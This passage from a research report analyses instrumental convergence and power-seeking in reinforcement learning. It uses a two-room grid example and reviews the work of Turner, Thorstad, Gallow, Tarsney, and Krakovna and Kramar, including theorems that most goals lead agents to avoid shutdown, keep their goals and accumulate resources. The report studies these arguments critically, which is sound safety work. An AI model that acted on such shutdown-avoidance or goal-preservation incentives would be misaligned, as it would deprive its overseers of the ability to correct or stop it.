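The start, the centre and the key are in one column, so the agent crosses the centre on the shortest way to the key and settles there only when it returns with the key. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that empowerment identifies a centre among possible futures and not just the middle of the map. The agent also fetches the key without having a task that needs one. The experiment has only one layout, and the horizon is long compared with the walk to the key, so it doesn't show how hard a key could be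 to get before the agent stopped fetching it.

Research on option discovery had already extended the doorway idea to keys. *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning* (Şimşek and Barto, 2004) defines an "access state" as one that lets the agent move to a part of the state space that is otherwise unavailable or hard to reach. Its examples include a doorway, an elevator and an airport, but also finishing one subtask so that the next can begin, and building a tool that makes new activities possible.

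Relative novelty scores a state by dividing the novelty of the states that follow it, including the state itself, by the novelty of the states that came before. The novelty of a group of states is 1 divided by the square root of the average number of visits to them. If the robot has visited each left-room position three times and then enters D and the positions beyond it for the first time, D scores √3, or about 1.73. The score doesn't depend on whether the robot can get back, so a one-way door can score as high as an ordinary one.

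They tried the method on a taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger on a five-by-five grid. A state records the taxi's square, the passenger's location and her destination. They counted 72 access states, of which 40 were squares where walls restrict movement and 32 marked a completed subtask. Over 100 runs, 78% of the subgoals the method found were subtask completions (arriving at the passenger's location or picking her up), and 4% were navigational bottlenecks. Picking up the passenger is like taking a key, because it lets the taxi do something new without moving. Every task in the test involved a passenger, so the result concerns one family of goals.

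### When a waypoint is convergent, and when it adds power

The altered houses suggest that a waypoint is instrumentally convergent when many goals lie beyond it and nothing can substitute for it. The cupboard removes most of the goals, and the second door supplies a substitute. Reaching a waypoint adds power only if the access it opens is greater or faster than the access it closes. The one-way door cuts the robot off from five positions and opens none that it couldn't already reach.

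When every move is certain to succeed, no move can raise POWER at γ = 1, so "more access" needs some limit. The key adds reachable outcomes only within a horizon of a few steps. With γ below 1, its benefit is that the agent reaches outcomes sooner.

A state can also add power without being convergent, as the centre of Harris's three-by-three grid does, since an agent can go around it.

The rule's assumptions about goals come from the calculations behind it, which treat every position alike. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or its environment give only limited support to convergence in Bostrom's sense. The five houses are an example, since small changes to one map reversed several rankings.

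### Resources as keys, survival as a condition

Lists of instrumental goals include goals that behave differently under this rule. For example, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes a formulation by Adam Bales and colleagues that groups "resource-acquiring, self-improving and shutdown-resisting subgoals". Planning research has terms that separate them. According to the textbook section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a transient goal must be true at some point in the plan, while a maintenance goal must be true in every state the agent passes through.

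Resources and access, such as money, computing power and permissions, are like keys. An agent must acquire them at some point before using them, and they matter because of what it can do afterwards. They also have many sources, so any one source is like one of two doors. For example, having enough money can be convergent even if no particular job or bank is.

The key is useful for five of the nine goals beyond its own position, but a second copy would be useful for none. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* similarly notes that a claim that agents will pursue some power doesn't establish how much they will pursue. Turner and colleagues conjecture, beyond what their theorems prove, that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

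Technology fits the same pattern, as the tool in Şimşek and Barto's list suggests. Self-improvement does too, but ordinary POWER doesn't capture it, because the measure assumes the agent already acts optimally. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version based on the policies an agent knows how to find. Their example has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only through actions it is very unlikely to discover. The environment stays the same, but with uniform rewards the agent's POWER by this measure rises as it learns, from 1/2 when it acts at random to 3/4 when it knows how to reach three of the states and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five.

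Survival is a condition to maintain, not a place the robot can travel to. If the original house had an "off" state that the robot could enter from any position and never leave, avoiding it would be optimal for nine of the ten possible goals, a larger share than for any waypoint in the five houses. But the robot is already on at the start and stays on at every step of every successful route, so an option for reaching "on" would stop as soon as it began.

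The search methods miss it for related reasons. The off state lies on no path between other states, so its betweenness is zero. If diverse density scored the condition "on" as a state, one failed run in which the robot stayed on throughout would reduce the score to zero. Measures of reach do respond, because entering the off state cuts POWER at γ = 1 from 0.91 to 0.5 and empowerment to zero. But they identify a state to avoid, whereas a bottleneck search looks for states to reach.

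Maintaining a condition can still create waypoints. Suppose the robot's battery lasts four moves, the robot is at L2 with three moves left, and the charger is at L3. The robot must now charge before it can reach R2, R3 or R4, so L3 becomes a necessary stop for three of the nine goals, although no shortest route had to pass through it before.

Goal preservation is even harder for a search to find, because an MDP keeps the reward function outside the states. A map would have to record the robot's current goal as well as its position. Suppose a robot at L2 has the goal of reaching R3, and a device at L1 changes the goal of any passing robot to staying at L4. Every route to the doorway goes through L1, so a bottleneck search on the map of positions would still direct the robot there. Going there does not serve the robot's present goal, because a robot that has passed L1 no longer tries to reach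 R3.

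## Which bottlenecks a hierarchical learner would turn into skills

An agent spends moves and computation learning each option before it gets any benefit. For Klissarov and colleagues, the central question about a learned hierarchy is whether its benefits outweigh the resources spent discovering it, and over what period. An option becomes worthwhile sooner if many of the agent's tasks use it, if it saves a lot of searching or planning each time, and if the agent can easily learn to reach its subgoal.

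An option can shorten or lengthen a search, depending on the task. Suppose the robot in the original nine-state world starts at L2, doesn't know where its goal is, and picks at random among its moves, including staying put. It takes 55.5 moves on average to reach R3. If each room also has an option that leads to the doorway, D, and the robot picks at random among its moves and this option, the average falls to 30.1 moves. But the same options slow down a search that should stay in one room, because they keep taking the robot out of it. From R2, the average time to reach R3 rises from about 9 moves to about 16. The figures for the nine-state world in this section are original calculations and don't come from the papers.

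### A criterion for the best hierarchy

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, asked which set of options would be best for an agent that faces a known collection of tasks in an unpredictable order. In their view, the best hierarchy is the one that makes the solutions easiest to find. They compare candidates as follows:

1. List the best path for every task, state by state and move by move.
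2. For each candidate hierarchy, imagine an agent that fills in its policies at random. For each task, it picks in every state among the moves and the options that can start there. Each option also has its own policy, which picks only among moves.
3. Calculate the probability that these random policies produce all the listed paths. This probability is the "model evidence", and the hierarchy with the highest evidence is optimal.

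To get from L2 to R3 without options, the robot must pick correctly among four possibilities at L2, five at L1, three at D and five at R1, so a random policy succeeds one time in 300. With the door options, it must pick the option among five possibilities at L2, R1 among three at D, and R3 among six at R1, so a random policy succeeds one time in 90. But the trip from L2 to L3 becomes harder, because the option adds a wrong choice at L2 and a random policy now succeeds one time in five instead of one in four.

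The robot also has to get the option's own policy right. For the left room, the probability of this is 1 in 320, but the robot has to do it only once because it can reuse the policy in every later task.

Solway and colleagues prove that the hierarchy with the highest evidence also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts the agent needs to find a solution by trial and error. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the numbers and converting the result back. The table applies a simplified version of their calculation, which counts only one way of producing each path, to all 72 trips in the house, one for each ordered pair of start and destination.

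| Options in each room | Attempts for L2 to R3 | Attempts for L2 to L3 | Typical attempts, all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 4 | 25 |
| One leading to the doorway | 90 | 5 | 18 |
| One leading to L4 or R4 | 540 | 5 | 34 |

The doorway row includes the training needed to learn the two options. They are worth learning because trips from L2 to five destinations all begin with the same two moves, and the robot has to learn those moves only once. An option for L4 saves no shared moves, since every position in the room is already one move away, and it adds a wrong choice to most trips.

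Solway and colleagues found the same ordering in a larger grid of rooms. An agent with options for reaching the doorways learned the shortest path much faster than one without options, and one with options for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either. They also scored four ways of dividing the grid, and the division with subgoals at the doorways had the highest evidence. The typical search time across the four ranged from 685 to 65,947 attempts. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the best hierarchy has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

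They conclude that methods for detecting bottlenecks approximate the best hierarchy but won't always match it. The criterion is also more of a standard than a learning method. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* explains that it takes optimal paths as the behaviour to encode, and an agent that is still learning doesn't have those paths.

### What people choose

Solway and colleagues ran four experiments with undergraduates to find out whether people discover such hierarchies on their own. In the first, 40 participants learned a map by selecting the three neighbours of each location shown to them. The map had two clusters joined by a single link, but participants never saw it whole. They were then asked to place a "bus stop" at one location and told that it would make later trips cheaper. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*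 reports that they tended to choose one of the two locations at the ends of the link, which are the best subgoals by the paper's criterion.

In the third experiment, participants judged whether a location was on the shortest route for a delivery, and the researchers compared response times for bottlenecks and other locations. The fourth used the Tower of Hanoi. Solway and colleagues conclude that the four experiments together suggest people spontaneously discover optimal hierarchies.

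In all four experiments, the assumed tasks were shortest-path problems between every pair of states, so they can't show whether people would still choose the bottleneck if most of their deliveries stayed on one side of it. Later work suggests that people respond to more than the layout. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, report that Tomov and colleagues found people also group states that often occur together or have similar rewards.

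### When most tasks stay in one room

By this criterion, whether the doorway is worth turning into a skill depends on the tasks. Suppose, as in the earlier betweenness example, that the robot starts in one of the rooms and its destination is in the other room with probability p. The door options divide the typical number of attempts by about 2.4 for trips between the rooms, but multiply it by about 1.24 for trips within a room. The two effects cancel when p is about 0.2, so the robot is better off without the options if fewer than about one trip in five crosses the doorway.

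Even then, the rule that selects local peaks of betweenness would keep the options. If one trip in a hundred involved a crossing, the options would make the robot's typical search about 22% longer.

The number of tasks also matters, because the robot has to learn the options before it can reuse them. When p is 4/7, its value if all destinations are equally likely, the evidence favours the door options only once the robot has about 29 different tasks. With fewer, it does better to learn each trip separately. An agent can reduce these drawbacks by learning when not to use an option, but it has to learn that for each new task.

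Poorly chosen options can do more damage than this, even causing what Klissarov and colleagues call "pathologically bad exploration". For example, an agent that commits to one of the corner options above travels a long way and then has to come back.

### Rewards on the way to a subgoal

Even when a doorway is worth reaching, an agent can learn a bad way of reaching it, because bottleneck methods usually reward an option only for arriving, without counting the task's own rewards.

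Suppose the house had a shortcut from L2 straight to D across a wet floor, where the robot takes damage worth −0.5. With γ at 0.9, an option trained only to reach D takes the shortcut, which is worth 1, over the dry route through L1, which is worth 0.9. If the training also includes the damage, the shortcut is worth 0.5 and the option takes the dry route. A planner that used the first option might wrongly conclude that a small reward in the right room wasn't worth the trip.

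*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training each option on the task's own reward plus a bonus that depends on a feature of the state where the option stops. The hallway options in Sutton's 1999 work already had this form, with the hallway as the feature. Including the task's reward matters most when the penalty is at the bottleneck itself. If entering D gave a reward of −1.5 and the bonus for reaching it were 1, an agent trained this way would do better to stay in the room, even though D is the most heavily used position on the map.

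Option-critic, an algorithm by Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup (2017), doesn't use subgoals. It adjusts the policies and stopping conditions of its options together to increase the task reward, so nothing in its design favors bottlenecks. A robot could cross the house using one option that stops at D, L1 or R1 and a second that continues to R3. The robot makes the same moves and earns the same reward in all three cases.

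The approach also needs reward to learn from. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) point out in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* that option-critic struggles when rewards are sparse. An option for finding the doorway would help most in that situation.

Training on tasks alone can still produce a preference for bottlenecks. Li and McClelland trained small neural networks to predict the shortest path between two nodes of a graph, one node at a time. They used 30 graphs with 8 nodes and 50 graphs with 15, and held back a quarter of the start and goal pairs for testing. When several paths were equally short, the training data included each equally often, but on the held-back pairs the networks tended to choose the one whose nodes had the highest average betweenness.

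The preference was small but appeared in all four training runs. It peaked early, then declined but stayed above chance. It persisted when Li and McClelland added extra paths to even out how often each node occurred. Networks trained on random walks, or on paths that visit every node once, did not develop it, so the preference depended on the tasks as well as the graphs. A preference among tied paths is much less than a skill that an agent can call on, and the networks learned from correct answers instead of rewards.

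### Subgoals that recent methods found

Bagaria and colleagues let an agent find its own subgoals in games where it sees only images. The agent estimates how novel each state is. When novelty rises sharply, the method identifies the parts of the image responsible and builds a classifier that checks only those parts. The classifier becomes the subgoal of a new option, which earns a reward whenever the classifier detects its target.

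The agent then chooses among its options, favouring those it is likely to complete. It scores each option by the task reward it has collected while following it, plus the estimated value of exploring from the subgoal. These criteria are close to the considerations listed at the start of this section, except that all the reuse occurs within one game.

One test was KeyCorridor, a grid of rooms where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, and is rewarded only when it completes the whole task. The subgoals included reaching a certain location with the yellow door open, and entering the locked room that contains a ball, regardless of where the key was. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they included entering a new room, standing near two skulls while holding a sword, and picking up a key with exactly one life left. The number of options levelled off at around 200.

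These subgoals are a mix of access points, tools and incidental details. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that some are useless, such as those that track moving enemies. Their method outperformed two agents without options and one whose subgoals had to match the whole image, in all three games they tried, over five training runs each.

To test whether the gain came from finding better subgoals or from representing them better, they also gave both kinds of hierarchical agent the same fixed set of novel states in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent whose subgoals had to match the whole image scored 0, and the one that checked only the relevant parts scored about 1,100. They suggest that a target that must match every detail is probably too small for the agent to learn to hit. A well-placed subgoal can therefore fail because it is too hard to reach.

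Crafting games make the dependence on the task more explicit. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, give the agent a list of resources, such as wood, stone and a pickaxe, and treat obtaining each one as a possible subgoal. The agent has to learn which resources lead to which others:

1. It first practises getting the resources that need no others, such as wood and stone.
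2. It adds one of these to a test set, plays many games in which it obtains the items in the set, and looks for new resources that become available.
3. It learns to obtain those, adds another item to the set, and repeats until it reaches the final goal.

Some resources require all their ingredients, as a pickaxe requires both wood and stone. For others, any one ingredient is enough. An ingredient of the first kind of resource is like a key in the altered houses, and an ingredient of the second kind is like one of two doors.

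In the second step, the agent can pick the next item at random or by its estimated causal effect on the final goal, which is how much having the item raises the chance of reaching that goal. Khorasani and colleagues prove that picking by effect takes much less training when the resources form a tree. For n resources, the training needed grows at most with (log n)², compared with at least n² for random picking. The proof assumes that the agent makes no mistakes about which resources lead to which.

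In practice the method makes mistakes. In 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of the game with a reward only for the final item, its learned map of resources had 12.3 wrong links on average, compared with 19.8 for an earlier causal method. It added fewer false links (6.3 against 15.6) but missed more real ones (6.0 against 4.2). All versions of the agent learned faster than the five other algorithms in the comparison.

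When every resource needs all its ingredients, ranking by causal effect selects, under certain conditions, only resources that lead to the final goal. An ingredient used in 99 other recipes would be left out if the one rewarded recipe didn't use it. The candidate subgoals were also listed from the start, so the experiment tests which subgoals an agent chooses to pursue, not which it would discover unaided.

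Shi and Li (2026), in *Topological Necessities*, took a different approach to the effort of reaching a subgoal by reusing subgoals across different robot bodies. From recordings of successful runs through a maze, they measured how widely the visited states spread out at each distance from the goal, and treated the narrowest stretches as "gates". They found the gates from recordings of a simple moving point, then used them to guide a simulated humanoid without retraining the gates.

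With the gates, the humanoid reached its goals in 96.1% of runs, compared with 85.3% for a planner that had the maze map but no gates, 49.5% with subgoals chosen by betweenness, and 39.2% with random subgoals. Most of the lead over the map planner came from one task with more than one route, where the success rate was 94.8% with the gates and 58.8% with the map planner. On the other three tasks, the success rate in the results table is 0.8 to 4.8 points higher with the gates, but Shi and Li write in the text that the map planner was ahead on two of them.

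The gates describe the maze and the goal, so a new body has to learn only how to move from gate to gate. The gates stop working when the maze changes. After Shi and Li blocked a passage, 7.3% of runs using the old gates reached the goal, compared with 92.0% using new gates found from the recordings that were still valid. Shi and Li note that their gates depend on the goal, whereas older bottleneck methods use statistics of movement that ignore it. In a simulated kitchen, the gates were moments in the task, such as when the robot's arm commits to contact with an object, rather than places on a map.

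### What an agent can achieve in practice

Learning an option doesn't change the robot's POWER as ordinarily defined. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with this definition using a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win.

In their version for agents that aren't optimal, a function pol returns the best policy the agent knows for each reward function and discount rate:

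POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[V_pol(s′, γ)]

Here s′ is the state that follows s when the agent acts on that policy, V_pol is the value the agent actually achieves from s′, and E averages over reward functions and chance. At γ = 1, the formula becomes a limit.

In their example with five final states, the agent first goes left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and the rest of the 10^(10¹⁰) actions lead to the fifth.

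The three policies in the example represent three stages of learning:

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach every final state except the two rare ones | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The figures assume that rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that γ is 1. The agent seeks POWER by going left at the second stage and right at the third. The environment is the same at both stages, so which state gives the agent more power depends on what it has learned to do.

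Turner and colleagues don't apply this to options, but it is easy to extend. Suppose the robot can move freely around the left room but hasn't learned to use the doorway. It can settle in four positions, so its practical POWER at γ = 1 is 0.8. Learning the door option adds D and raises it to 0.83. Learning to move around the right room then raises it to 0.9, which was its ordinary POWER from the start. The door option adds little by itself, but a robot that starts on the left can't use the skills for the right room without it.

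The gain also depends on what the agent can already do, and is much larger for its first way into a region than for its second. In the house with two doors, a robot that has learned to use D and the right room can settle in nine of the ten positions. An option for the second door, E, would raise its POWER only from 0.90 to 0.91.

All these figures average over every possible placement of the rewards. If only one in a hundred of a robot's trips crosses the doorway, learning to cross raises the share of its tasks it can complete from 99% to 100%. Learning the option expands what this robot could do by as much as it would for a robot that crosses more often, but brings it very little reward for the effort.

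### A conditional prediction

If an agent spends resources to learn options and keeps those that help with its training tasks, it should adopt access points, tools and shared ingredients as subgoals roughly in proportion to how often those tasks need them. Their usefulness for all conceivable goals should matter only to the extent that the training tasks resemble that wider set. This is an inference from Solway and colleagues' criterion, the results above and the calculations for the house, and none of these papers tests it directly.

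The proportion is only rough, since in the house the door options are worth having only if at least about one trip in five needs them. The prediction also applies less well to agents that create options from novelty, such as Bagaria and colleagues' agent, because they may learn to reach a room that no task requires. It covers which options an agent acquires, but not whether the agent stops using an option that no longer helps.

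A subgoal's usefulness for the training tasks nearly matches its usefulness across many goals when those tasks are spread evenly over a large set of goals, but the two can differ greatly for a specialised agent. A robot trained only to tidy a kitchen would have good reason to learn to open drawers but none to learn to earn money, although money would help with many more goals.

An experiment could test this by training the same learner in the same two-room house while varying the share of trips that go between the rooms, say 1%, 20% and 50%. A learner that keeps options because they help with its tasks should reliably keep the doorway option only at 50%, while one that picks local peaks of betweenness should keep it at all three shares.

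## Whether usefulness for most goals predicts what an agent pursues

The kitchen robot has no reason to learn to earn money, even if money would help with many other goals. Yet when Bostrom states the instrumental convergence thesis, he infers what agents with many different goals are likely to pursue from what would help them.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad separates two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

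In the nine-state world, the doorway's usefulness mostly predicts whether a robot will go through it. A robot whose only goal is R3 will go through D, because there is no other way and crossing takes only time. The prediction can fail when the robot has something else to gain, as when a shortsighted one took the smaller reward at L3 instead.

Arguments for catastrophic risk need a third claim, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". It holds that many agents would pursue these values to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The question of degree arises only for things an agent can keep accumulating, such as money or computing power. It doesn't arise for a doorway, because a robot gains nothing by crossing more often than it needs to.

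### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish that agents will catastrophically disempower people, partly because they address a different subject. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would explain why a system already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. The step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources is a conjecture. It doesn't follow from agents seeking POWER, because an agent that seeks POWER may only want to be well placed to save the whales.

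This objection doesn't affect the doorway, because in the house the map itself links where a robot ends up to whether it passes D.

His next objection does apply to both. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down, and designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that, for most goals, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering a room. That would give designers an easy fix for shutdown avoidance, unless a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

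The doorway's scores can be changed in the same way. (The house calculations in this section are original to this report.) Suppose L4 becomes ten neighbouring cushions, which are separate positions with the same connections L4 had. From L2, the best route now includes D for 5 of 18 goals instead of 5 of 9, and D's share of shortest paths falls from 57% to 38%. But a robot that sees the cushions as one place is still just as likely to have a goal in the right room. Betweenness and optimality probability therefore both depend on how the world is divided into states.

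Thorstad's last objection is that permutations of an agent's rewards are "motivationally inert". The theorems compare an agent's rewards with rearranged versions, but the agent acts on the rewards it has. The comparison matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doubts that a different upbringing could easily have swapped the two. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but hardly raises the chance that he would have had such values.

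This objection applies fully to waypoints. If a robot learned to work in the left room, the fact that the right room has four positions does not make the robot likely to want one of them. How much the objection weakens the case for risk depends on how well training works. Thorstad expects capable systems with broad training to avoid the mistakes of a simple agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Part of his evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o rejected a harmful way of curing cancer, but this shows how the model answers a hypothetical question, not how a trained agent acts.

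### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) similarly distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what it pursues. He writes that being a billionaire might help him, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He then assumes for the sake of argument that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants, and works out which choices the agent would favour.

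Gallow calls the agent Sia. Each possible world, or complete way things could turn out, has a number for how well it satisfies her desires, and Gallow treats these numbers as random. Each has the same expected value, is equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount, and is independent of the others. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected satisfaction. In most of his analysis, each act leads to its own set of worlds, so she can care about how she gets a result as well as the result itself.

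For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, the chances can differ, and Gallow finds three biases.

- **Less left to chance.** An act with an uncertain outcome averages over several worlds, so it is less often the best act and less often the worst. Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution, two acts have certain outcomes and a third leads to one of four equally likely worlds. Sia then picks each certain act 36% of the time and the uncertain one 28%.
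- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires now would make her take the first. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever prize she prefers. She is comparing the better of two worlds with a single world, so she keeps her desires two times in three if all the numbers have the same distribution.
- **More choices later.** If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four later prizes, and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits four times in five.

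Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. The bias towards later choices can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Gallow finds that, all else equal, she is much more likely to play if she commits to a whole plan at the start, because many more plans begin that way. Bias in his sense is also weak, since it means only that a choice has a chance above 1/N when N choices are available.

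*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the claim about desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The bias towards later choices does apply to a doorway, but its size depends on what the robot's desires are about. If the robot at L2 cares only about where it settles, the earlier count of 5 goals in 9 applies, and it goes to D or beyond 56% of the time. If instead every route has its own random value and the robot never visits a position twice, 85 of its 101 possible routes, including staying put, reach D, so it goes to the doorway 84% of the time. The 84% figure assumes that the robot values each way of reaching R3 independently of the others, which is hard to believe of a robot that wants to be at R3.

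### Three strengths of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis. He reads Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper as finding that convergent power-seeking lacks support, but not as disproving it.

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each situation gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about through its choices. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are random. Tarsney assumes only that their distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities in advance, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

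He then defines three strengths of convergence for an agent choosing between two situations. A goal is weakly convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more of it, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. Power in his sense means a wider set of lotteries, and he makes "wider" precise in four ways:

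| When one situation gives more power than another | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Strict |
| It lets the agent shift every lottery the other offers in any direction | Absolute |
| It offers more once outcomes are relabelled | Weak |
| It allows shifts in any direction once outcomes are relabelled | Strict |

Survival counts as power by the definition in the top row, with some idealisation, because a living agent could get the same result as dying by doing nothing. But Gallow's Sia may care whether she is dead or merely idle, so the two need not be equally good to her. Much of the disagreement about survival depends on whether an agent can have desires about such differences.

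None of these definitions singles out the doorway. If only the robot's final position matters and moving carries no penalty, the robot can bring about the same lotteries from anywhere in the house. With the one-way door, power in Tarsney's sense falls when the robot goes through, just as POWER does.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can be convergent, even weakly, without further knowledge of the agent's goals. His example works with three or more outcomes. With nine, the agent in one situation rules out one outcome and gets one of the other eight at random. In the other situation, it makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

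An "easy to please" agent, which finds eight outcomes perfect and one worthless, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 0.91 from the alternative. A "hard to please" agent, which wants only one outcome, gets 0.125 and 0.27 from the same two options. Both kinds of agent fit, or nearly fit, Tarsney's assumptions, so predicting the choice requires knowing which kind is more common.

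This problem affects ordinary waypoints. A robot at L2 with one rewarded position needs the doorway for five of its nine possible goals. A robot at L2 with eight equally rewarded positions never needs it, because even if L2 is the one unrewarded position, the robot can step to L3 and stay there. Each robot's set of possible goals treats all nine positions alike, so assuming that no position is special doesn't determine how convergent the doorway is.

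Tarsney expects the theory to predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome, because most goals make such power attractive. In a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it wants, he thinks the theory may predict little. Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others, and he leaves open when it does. For example, if friends ordering pizza would all defer to any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

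### Turner's verdict on his own argument

Alexander Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the theorems to a wider audience. In one example, which resembles a doorway, an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. With independent random rewards, a shortsighted agent waits half the time and a farsighted one waits two-thirds of the time. Turner writes that as agents care more about the future, more goals favour going through the "*Wait!* bottleneck". He adds that driving to the airport is convergent for people travelling to random places on Earth, but not for someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere.

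In May 2023 he added a note at the top of the post saying he still thought it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

Even if most reward functions make a certain action optimal, it doesn't follow that most trained agents will take it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give the reason in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. During training, reward adjusts the network and so changes how it behaves in new situations, but that doesn't ensure that the network will try to obtain reward outside training.

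### Decision-makers that aren't optimal

Turner's note points readers to this 2022 paper as a more realistic treatment. The paper drops the assumption that agents are optimal and examines whether changing some input to the decision-making process, such as a utility function or the reward function developers use in training, would change the decision.

Turner and Tadepalli introduce the counting argument with Pac-Man, who can die to a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple:

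1. Take any utilities that make death the best outcome, such as 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple.
2. Swap the values of death and the cherry. The cherry is now best, so Pac-Man survives.
3. Go back to the original utilities and swap death and the apple instead. The apple is now best, so he survives again.
4. No two starting points lead to the same swapped version. Every set of utilities that favours death therefore has two partners of its own that favour survival.

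Of the six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, two favour death and four favour survival.

These steps don't require Pac-Man to maximise anything. Suppose there are n ways to rearrange the input, each of which turns a choice of A into a choice of B. If the rearranged inputs are all allowed and all different, at least n times as many inputs lead to B as to A. This covers a program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1, but not one that always chooses death, because no input would change its choice.

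Their longer example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent starts in one room of a temple and can reach far more game screens after 1,000 steps by leaving than by staying. A program that picks the final screen with the highest reward therefore leaves the room under most reward functions.

For a trained agent, the result depends on how well the training explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where each kind of item has a different positive reward. They argue that if its agent stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword elsewhere, so swapping the two rewards would make the agent leave to fetch the sword.

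These are arguments about what training would produce, not results from training runs. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be easier to redirect, and so more likely to seek power. They also list cases where their results are not a concern, such as an AI aligned with human interests or one whose decisions don't depend on the input.

Exchanging the rewards of the house's two rooms gives n = 1, so the earlier result for the doorway holds for any decision process that responds to such an exchange. A robot whose training never finds the door is in the same position as DQN. Dropping the assumption of optimality therefore extends the result for waypoints to more decision processes, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about permutations, because developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling them.

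### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals in the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end.

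They then place the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. The shutdown state gives its reward only once, while an agent that stays on can return to other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. All rewards are zero or more. The proof goes as follows:

1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of any state whose total discounted visits could exceed one.
2. Swap the rewards of shutdown and one such state. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
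3. The agent saw neither state in training, so the swapped goal still fits the training.
4. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that don't, so a share of at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown.

If a robot encountered the nine-state world as a new environment, with an off switch at L2, n would depend on γ. At a γ of 0.55, the four left-hand positions and D qualify, so the robot would avoid the switch for at least five in six goals. Above a γ of about 0.68, all nine positions qualify and the share is at least nine in ten.

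Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions they would like later work to test or relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal in training and that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the discount rate is high, and that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training.

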